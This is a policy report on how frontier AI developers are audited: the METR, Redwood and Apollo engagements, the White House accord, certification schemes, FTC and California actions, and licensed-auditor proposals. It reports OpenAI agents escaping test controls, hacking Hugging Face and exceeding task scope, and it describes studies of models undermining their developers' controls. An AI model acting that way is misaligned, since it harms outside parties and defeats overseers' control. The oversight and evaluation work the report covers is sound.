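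OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so customers have to rely on OpenAI's statement when judging whether the monitoring works today.

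### Embedded evaluation at Anthropic

These visits were short and each followed a fixed set of questions. An embedded evaluator stays longer and can investigate anything that looks suspicious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation on 12 September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, explains that embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release, question employees and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

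Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI, in negotiating terms with outside reviewers, had both sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (the design of the networks).

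Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for assessors, and METR is in the highest. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

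A METR report from November gives an idea of how such publication rights work in practice, although Anthropic says the project began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI accounted for much of the change.

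Readers cannot check most of the grounds for this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its broadest conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is more than it could do after testing OpenAI's monitoring system, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that it considered open to several interpretations.

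Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the acceleration would help other developers speed up too, increasing the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors. Outsiders without access to the evidence cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

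### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman's September pledge was to match what Anthropic had promised. The agreements that OpenAI signed in November assign each of four assessors a particular task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining OpenAI's controls, whether models do so in demanding tests or have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
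- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to see whether its finished models behave as intended. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.
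- Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. It will write two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. As thezvi reports, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This protects OpenAI against careless remarks by its staff, but it could also keep Apollo from publishing an employee's private account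 of pressure to approve a launch if no document can corroborate it.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can choose which employees Apollo interviews and can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI stated in a footnote that METR's task is smaller than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

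ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing the assessors' access as "deep", with source code, training data and monitoring systems among the materials offered. thezvi points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy, and that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat. Both accounts can be accurate, because an assessor may see a great deal about one training run and nothing about how managers decided what to do with the model.

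If the teams started on the day OpenAI signed, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December 2026 and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027.

### The cases compared

The levels in the AAL column below are this report's own judgments, based on the definitions of Brundage and colleagues, not grades given by an assessor or developer. They reflect the depth of the evidence, because none of these cases was a full audit against agreed criteria.

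| Case | Access | Scope | Right to publish | AAL (editorial placement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage risk report, 2025 | Unredacted drafts, other internal material | One written safety argument | METR published its review | AAL-1 |
| METR on gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI's test method and results | Improvements possible within 14 business days | METR published an account after the release | Below AAL-1 |
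| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers, six days on site | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour | OpenAI could redact, assessors could say so | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Internal code, documents, some staff, three weeks | One safeguard | Broad summary only, redactions not disclosed | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence |
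| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, 2026 | Internal data supplied over about 11 weeks, staff interviews | One trend and its causes | Anthropic could redact, METR could say so | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to that of an internal risk team | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Could reach AAL-2 |
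| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and staff | Four claims about subversion | Two reports, redactions explained | AAL-1, possibly AAL-2 |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Samples from one training run | Misbehaviour in that run | Reports to follow | AAL-1, possibly AAL-2 |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, tests and safety documents | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing on internal-only models | AAL-1 |
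| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Model internals during training | Monitoring and debugging | Some findings | Not an audit |

The sabotage review shows why the placements are low. METR had an unredacted safety argument, which Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, but it took many of Anthropic's answers on trust, which is typical of AAL-1. The Hugging Face team, by contrast, worked from raw records, but only on the questions OpenAI had agreed to. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, although even employee-like access would support that level only if METR used it to gather evidence across the company. METR cannot reach AAL-3 while Anthropic withholds its model architecture.

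### Effects on developers

The test of OpenAI's monitoring system is the clearest example of private assessors finding faults that the developer had missed. OpenAI already knew about the attack in the Hugging Face case, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions about Anthropic's speed matched his own. The public gained more from those two investigations than the developers did, because the public had depended on the companies' accounts.

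The known responses to these assessments are mostly software fixes and revised documents. The gpt-oss review probably came closest to influencing a release, since METR's recommendations went to the group that advises OpenAI on dangerous capabilities. ITPro reported that OpenAI later decided not to release its next Astra model because, by the company's own account, the new agent had not kept to the scope of its tasks. No private assessor is known to have prompted that decision. Assessors could also have influence that is hard to see from outside, since a developer that expects a review may take more care beforehand, and the review would not show it.

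The announced engagements cover some of the questions that fell outside the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo is to study what training rewarded, and METR will look for failures across a whole training run. Other questions remain open. The Hugging Face team could not examine whether the attack was part of a pattern, and California's attorney general has since alleged in a lawsuit that it was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. None of the announced engagements aims to account for all of a developer's computing power, so they could miss a hidden training run. No private assessor has yet published a check of whether managers at a frontier developer followed the company's safety policy when a launch was at stake. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers company practices, so METR could be the first to publish one.

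## The case for voluntary assurance without a dedicated regulator

The developers agreed to these assessments without a regulator ordering them, and supporters of voluntary assurance think the whole industry should work this way. Companies would agree on standards, hire outsiders to check compliance, and be held liable in the ordinary courts if they lied about the results.

### The argument for private standards

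*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) is a detailed academic defence of this view. It defines a standard as an agreed specification of how a technology should work or how a company should manage it. Standards bodies usually write standards by consensus among companies, often with academics and campaign groups taking part, and nobody has to adopt them.

Mueller and Yoo compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice, and conclude that standards are the better of two imperfect options. They do not measure either against an ideal system, which would be democratically accountable, expert, precise, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, because these aims conflict. Public consultation, for example, makes a rule more accountable but slower to write.

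Much of Mueller and Yoo's case rests on speed. Before making a rule, an American agency usually has to invite comments, analyse the likely effects and consult other agencies, which can take years. Companies must then follow the rule until the agency changes it, even if someone has found a better method. Mueller and Yoo think any first set of government specifications for AI would almost certainly need heavy revision. Under voluntary standards, companies could try several methods at once and keep the ones that worked.

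The state could avoid this problem by setting a target and leaving the method to the company, as it does with limits on air pollution. Mueller and Yoo reply that the risks of AI are too varied to reduce to a numerical limit. They have a point, since even a coding agent's rate of wrongful deletions is hard to measure. But private bodies face the same difficulty, because an industry committee can't write a good test for a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

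One of the stronger arguments for voluntary assurance is that the people who build AI systems see how those systems fail, and governments struggle to hire such people when a new PhD can earn as much as $800,000 a year in the private sector. Mueller and Yoo also point to poor technical choices by governments. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let the police read encrypted communications. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious security flaws, and the government dropped it within a few years.

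Markets have sometimes chosen the better standard. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a home network, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. This example is less helpful for safety standards, because a buyer notices within minutes if a wireless connection is bad but may never learn that a company tested its AI model against a weak standard. The harm may also fall on someone who bought nothing. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not attacking anyone or running any tests at the time.

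Mueller and Yoo accept part of this objection. Companies have good commercial reasons to adopt standards that make their products work together, but less reason to adopt standards that add costs without any quick benefit. Mueller and Yoo give the example of reducing algorithmic bias. From a company's point of view, many tests for catastrophic risk also add costs without any quick benefit.

Opponents of licensing also worry that it protects established firms. Once a government has licensed a few auditors, they benefit from rules that make it hard for others to enter. Licensing could be especially restrictive in a field with only a few hundred specialists. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the White House accord for letting developers choose auditors who hold no government licence.

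Private standards can protect established firms too. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that large companies have full-time standards staff and may steer a standard towards requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. But they point out that big companies also lobby regulators, and that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers often want different things. They suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants and giving practical help to groups with less money. These safeguards are sensible, but somebody has to impose them on the standards body.

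### Why companies might comply

Voluntary assurance works only if companies have a reason to accept checks that could embarrass them. Customers and insurers might insist on proof, as Brundage expects. Developers also have a reason to worry about one another, since an accident at one company can damage them all. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that hacks by OpenAI's agents had increased public fear of AI, and that more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who backed stricter limits. Those limits would apply even to developers that had been careful.

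This shared interest gives every developer a stronger reason to want strict standards for the others than to follow them itself, because a company that skips a month of testing may launch first while its rivals still suffer part of the harm from any accident. An industry group can reduce this temptation if it can detect and punish cheating, which is difficult when members choose their own auditors and keep the reports private.

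Mueller and Yoo put more weight on the fear of regulation. Legislators may impose harsher rules if private efforts look inadequate, so companies have a reason to adopt demanding standards first. This works only if the threat is believable, and Mueller and Yoo want governments to keep watching the industry and periodically reconsider whether to step in.

Their version of voluntary assurance therefore depends on a government that is able and willing to regulate. President Trump has weakened the threat of federal regulation by telling AI companies to police themselves. State governments currently make the threat of regulation more believable, since some have passed audit laws and others have taken developers to court.

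### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the most prominent attempt to put this view into practice. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It has one page of text and a page of signatures. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

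1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the danger that a model might break into computer systems on its own.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
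4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal and external teams and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The third layer marked a change for the Trump administration. Eastland writes that officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

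The accord has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties, gives no agency the job of supervising it and creates no government certificate. The signatories did not agree on what qualifications auditors need, what counts as independence, which methods to use or what a report should contain. They also made no commitment to publish the results, so the public may hear only a company's own account of an audit it passed.

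Desai, whose firm Schellman would like to do such work, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls and would be judging its own work. Another might agree to a scope so narrow that the auditor never looks at the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have other professionals review the quality of their audits.

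Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the developer's controls work as intended, so even a rigorous audit would be only as demanding as the developer's own policy. If a developer intended its monitoring system to cover only half of its internal AI agents, the auditor could truthfully report that the system worked.

The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop common standards. This carries a legal risk because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits against AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies that agreed on a minimum testing period before each launch could face a similar claim, even if the agreement made everyone safer.

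On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set deadlines of 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January for settling minimum standards. Reuters reports that the companies also agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team and announce how they would introduce the internal controls. They said they would aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January.

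The order of these dates is awkward, since each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will probably use. This could be useful if the auditor pressed for stricter standards, but an auditor who helped write them would have the conflict of interest that Desai describes. The White House announced no requirements for the auditors or for publication.

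Cato supports the accord but sees large gaps in it. A new developer that never signed would have made no commitments, and smaller companies had no say in terms that may one day apply to them. Cato also asks which agency would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the government might punish a company in other ways, such as through export controls. In Cato's view, this uncertainty gives the executive wide power to penalise AI companies with little justification. This complaint is partly an argument for clearer public rules, because a regulator with written powers could act less arbitrarily than officials whose powers are undefined.

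### How the industry schemes work

Companies that want an outside opinion before the accord's standards are ready can already choose from several schemes, though most were not designed for frontier developers.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to control how it develops or uses AI. The company first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It then identifies the risks, assesses how its AI systems could affect people, chooses its controls and explains why it left any out. Its own staff check that the management system works, and senior managers review the results.

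An outside certifier first reads the documents, then checks, on site or remotely, whether employees follow them. The company must correct any serious failings before it receives a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets competence requirements for the people who carry out these audits. A national accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is fit to do the work.

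A buyer who sees the certificate knows that the developer has an organised process for finding and handling AI risks. This has some value, because a company without such a process may not notice problems until customers complain. But the standard does not set a maximum failure rate for a coding agent or limit the information about biological weapons that a model may contain, so two certified developers could accept very different levels of risk. As Mueller and Yoo note, most of the AI standards ISO and IEC have issued so far deal with management, governance and terminology.

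The buyer should also check the certificate's scope, because a developer could obtain one for its business software while leaving out its research models. A customer who saw only the logo might assume the certificate covered the whole company.

AIUC-1, the standard written by the insurer AI Underwriting Company, assesses the product more directly. A business that sells an AI agent has its controls audited and its agent tested, and the insurer can use the results to decide what cover to offer and at what price. The insurer loses money if the standard misses faults that lead to claims, so it has a financial reason to keep the standard demanding. This incentive is probably the best answer supporters of voluntary assurance have to the charge that industry standards are always weak.

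Desai says that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offers AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, an examination in which accountants report on a service company's controls over areas such as security. The joint scheme includes new technical tests every quarter, much more often than a yearly audit, although a developer may change its agent several times between tests.

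A hospital or bank can learn something useful from an AIUC-1 certificate about the agent it plans to buy, but little about how the company behind the underlying model trains it, protects its weights or uses more powerful versions internally. Insurers also have little financial reason to worry about a catastrophe that would cost far more than their policies cover, because they pay only up to a fixed sum for specified losses.

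The Frontier Model Forum brings developers together to describe good practice, including in how they use outside assessments. The AI Evaluator Forum represents evaluators, who want proper conditions for their work. Its standard, AEF-1, can help a reader judge whether an assessor had enough time and freedom, but not whether the model is safe. Developers can also ignore the standard, and SecureBio had much less time with OpenAI's Astra model than it usually requires.

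| Scheme | Subject | What a buyer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI, within a stated scope | The company has a working process for handling AI risks | What its models can do and how often they fail |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier | The certifier is competent to audit AI management | Anything specific about the developer |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | An AI agent and the seller's controls | The agent and controls met the standard when last tested | How the developer trains, protects and internally uses the underlying model |
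| Frontier Model Forum practices | Developers' methods | What leading developers regard as good practice | Whether a particular developer follows it |
| AEF-1 | The conditions of an outside evaluation | Whether the evaluator had suitable working conditions | Whether the model is safe |

A frontier developer could hold every certificate in this table even if no outsider had looked for hidden training runs or asked whether managers overruled the safety team. Brundage and colleagues designed their higher assurance levels to cover such questions, but no industry scheme yet certifies developers against those levels.

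### Whether buyers demand proof

The schemes can grow only if someone is willing to pay for the certificates, directly or through higher prices. Businesses that buy AI agents have a clear reason to pay, since a faulty agent could delete their files or leak their customers' data. The AICPA's decision to offer AIUC-1 suggests that accountants expect to find customers, but it does not show that those customers would pay for an audit of the company that made the model.

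Investors are in a better position to ask for an audit, because they could lose money if a developer causes a disaster. So far the lack of audits does not seem to have deterred many of them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that put AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion in 2026, with half linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That is about $183 billion linked to two companies that had not undergone a full audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose. Some investors may have made their own checks, but the public can't rely on them if they are kept private.

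The British government has tried to build a market for AI assurance without requiring anyone to buy it. DSIT's roadmap focuses mostly on improving the supply of assurance through better-trained assessors, recognised professional standards and access to the information assessors need. UKAS's work on accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers has the same aim. These measures should make it easier for willing customers to find competent assessors, but they do less to persuade reluctant developers to hire one.

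Public demand for oversight is also hard to turn into an audit. In an AP-NORC poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Someone who holds this view can stop using ChatGPT, but a single subscriber cannot make OpenAI let an auditor read its internal messages. People who never use AI have no purchase to withhold. They can express their demand by voting, but that leads to public rules rather than voluntary assurance.

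Smaller companies that want a certificate may be unable to afford one. Desai warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for them, much of the market will go unchecked. A cheaper, less thorough audit would avoid that problem, but buyers would have to understand how little it covered.

### Enforcing promises through general law

Supporters of voluntary assurance argue that existing law already holds companies to their promises, because it punishes deception. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Mueller and Yoo want the government to use such powers against companies that falsely claim to follow a standard. They note that the FTC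 has already acted against firms for misrepresenting what their AI systems could do. Cato also thinks the FTC might be able to punish a company that broke its public commitments under the accord.

The FTC can enforce a developer's promise most easily when the promise is precise. If a developer announced that an outside firm had audited its latest model and no audit had taken place, the FTC could point to a plainly false statement. Proving that a developer's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, and a deception case against a developer that had promised nothing would be harder still. The law may therefore encourage companies to make vague promises or none.

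Courts can also hold a careless company liable for injuries it causes, whatever it promised. Mueller and Yoo expect private standards to matter in these cases because a company could cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, though a court would not have to accept this as proof. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies some reason to follow good standards, but less reason to prevent a disaster too large for them to pay for.

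#### The FTC investigation

On 30 September, the day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. CBS News, citing Axios, reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and planned to send demands to other organisations later.

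The FTC can therefore require evidence that a private assessor can only request. But it issued the demands to gather information, without accusing either company of breaking the law. The investigation has not yet shown that the FTC can enforce a voluntary safety promise.

The FTC also has competing duties. Crowell & Moring report that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to keep the United States ahead in AI. The group was given 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Ferguson may manage both jobs fairly, but supporters of the accord are relying on an enforcement agency whose head also helps promote the industry.

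#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large, and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

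Part of California's case against OpenAI concerns what the state calls "misleading statements to consumers and the public" (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the court agrees, developers will have a strong reason to make sure their safety statements are true.

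The nuisance claim could matter even more, because it does not depend on what OpenAI promised. If it succeeds, that would suggest that a developer has to test dangerous models safely whether or not it has joined any scheme. Courts would then have to decide what safe testing involves, and might well look to industry standards. If the claim fails, general law will look like a much weaker substitute for specific rules.

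OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out one company over a problem that every major developer had found. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cited the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. OpenAI is thus already using voluntary assessment in its public defence. But the assessors from METR and Redwood had no mandate to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their report cannot settle the main question in the lawsuit.

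Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure places to run tests, and that he also seeks $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, less than the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the lowest likely cost of an AAL-1 audit. The court could count violations differently and reach a far higher total, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

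Even a state attorney general has had trouble getting information from OpenAI. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. In the complaint, he says OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Either way, four months after the attack the state was still arguing over basic evidence that an auditor already inside the company might have seen within days.

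The lawsuit is at an early stage, and The Vanguard USA notes that no court has tested the allegations. Other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. In one case, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of falsely assuring users that the product was safe. Such claims fit deception law more easily because the people harmed were customers who may have relied on what OpenAI told them, whereas Hugging Face's losses did not come from trusting an advertisement.

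California may also have firmer commitments to rely on than the White House does. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting, says that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025 when he cleared the company's restructuring. The agreement reportedly required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Bonta had bargaining power that a customer or private auditor rarely has, because OpenAI needed the state's approval.

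## The case for licensed private auditors under public supervision

Supporters of licensed auditing want public authorities to have permanent leverage of the kind Bonta briefly had over OpenAI. Private firms would still do the testing, but they would need a licence, which the state could revoke.

### Two deficits

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Gillian Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which their scheme would regulate. They first circulated the idea in December 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

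Hadfield and Clark think governments have a "technical deficit". A legislature can require AI to be safe or fair, but it struggles to turn that into a test an engineer could run. The European Union's AI Act, for example, makes providers of general-purpose AI assess systemic risks without telling them how to measure those risks or what level is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark say governments usually place a false hope in standards bodies to fill in such details. ISO/IEC 42001 has a company write its own AI objectives and then manage itself against them, so the company still makes the technical decisions.

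Industry has the opposite problem, a "democratic deficit". The first standards bodies dealt with products such as screw threads and steel rails, in which the public had little stake beyond wanting the parts to fit. Even when lives depended on a standard, as with steam boilers on riverboats, everyone agreed that the goal was to prevent explosions. Writing a standard for bias in AI is different because it requires choosing between conflicting ideas of fairness. Judges, juries and regulators normally make such choices, and they answer to the public in a way that an ISO committee does not. Most members of these committees work for companies that will adopt the standard. Outsiders also have to pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

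Mueller and Yoo would bring more groups into the standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark don't think this solves the problem, because a more open committee still wouldn't answer to voters.

The democratic argument seems weaker for the catastrophic risks that most frontier assessments cover, because hardly anyone wants AI to help terrorists. But a model that refuses more questions about viruses will also turn away more medical researchers. Developers currently decide how much of one harm to accept in order to reduce the other, and people may reasonably disagree with their choices.

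### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators, each with its own way of achieving it. Companies that build or use AI would then have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. A private regulator might pursue it in the traditional way, by writing rules and fining companies that break them. It might also build software that reads data from the cars and flags dangerous driving. Hadfield and Clark are mainly interested in the software. They expect investors to pay for new regulatory technology once companies have to buy it, and they doubt that public agencies would develop it even if they could hire the engineers.

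These private regulators could order a company to fix a problem, whereas the auditors that Brundage and colleagues describe could only recommend a fix. The regulators would have this power because the company would have signed a contract to follow their rules and the government would have authorised them to enforce those rules.

Companies could choose their regulator and switch between regulators. In theory this would not weaken safety, because all regulators would have to meet the same public target and so could compete only on cost and efficiency.

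Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would first announce when it expected to license testing companies and the date by which every frontier developer must have hired one. It would set up an expert group to judge applicants against a broad principle: their testing should justify high confidence that terrorists could not use the model to make dangerous toxins more easily. The group would decide what counts as high confidence, give applicants early guidance, re-examine licensed companies often at first, and replace parts of the principle with specific requirements as knowledge improved.

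A private regulator could hold licences in several countries. One country might accept regulators that check a facial recognition system's training data, while another might accept only those that test the finished product. A company that sold in both countries could hire one regulator licensed in both, or hire two. Hadfield and Clark think this would be easier than persuading governments to agree on common rules. They cite an attempt to harmonise medical device regulation, which began in 1992 and failed after twenty years.

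### How a regulator loses its licence

Before receiving a licence, a private regulator would have to show that its methods could achieve the public outcome, and the government would keep checking afterwards. In banking, for example, officials could audit random samples of transactions from the banks a regulator supervises to measure how much money laundering the regulator had missed. If the regulator performed badly, the government could attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

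This threat isn't credible if the regulator's clients have nowhere else to go. Hadfield and Clark therefore want governments to make switching regulators easy and perhaps to cap each regulator's market share. They admit that the market may not work at all where only two or three companies build a given type of AI. Frontier AI is close to that limit. If the six companies that signed the White House accord were divided among five regulators, four of the regulators would have only one client each.

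Outcomes are also much harder to measure for frontier AI than for cars or banks. A government can count road accidents, but it can't wait for biological attacks in order to compare regulators. It would also learn almost nothing about the quality of the testing from a year without an attack. It would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the kind of expertise the government lacked when it hired private regulators for that reason.

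Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical staff, but expect the staff's job to be more manageable because officials might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This advantage would be much smaller for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers.

A government could choose a target that is easier to measure. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Officials can check this quickly, but a model could pass while answering one in twenty dangerous questions, and an attacker needs to find only one of those questions.

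Hadfield and Clark worry in particular about two past failures. Credit rating agencies misjudged risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis. At the time, they had no formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft before the two 737 MAX crashes, although government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate. In both cases the state had handed work to private bodies without paying for proper supervision. Hadfield and Clark say their model cannot make up for a government that is unwilling to regulate.

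### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, drew heavily on Hadfield and Clark but made the audit optional. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that licenses private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. A developer that wanted a certificate would choose one of these bodies and undergo an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue it in tort (the law of civil claims for injury and damage) for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

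Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to deal with such misuse. If a fraudster cheats people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and Ball believes AI will become as basic to the economy as the phone network. He also worries that judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. Tort law also compensates victims inefficiently, since by most estimates only about half of the money awarded reaches them.

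Unlike a phone company, an AI model can help plan the fraud and write the script, so the comparison has limits. Half of an award is a poor return, but Ball's scheme could leave the victim with nothing from the developer. He notes that a federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% of its money to victims, but he doesn't propose a similar fund for AI.

The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would not affect consumer protection or civil rights law. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a company's secure test environment and attacks outsiders. OpenAI's agents did something close to this to Hugging Face 16 months later, and a certificate under Ball's scheme would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over that attack.

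If the commission found that a private body had been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations, it could revoke the body's licence. Every developer with a certificate from that body would then lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball intends this as a deterrent. A careful company would have reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency, because it could lose its protection after another client's disaster.

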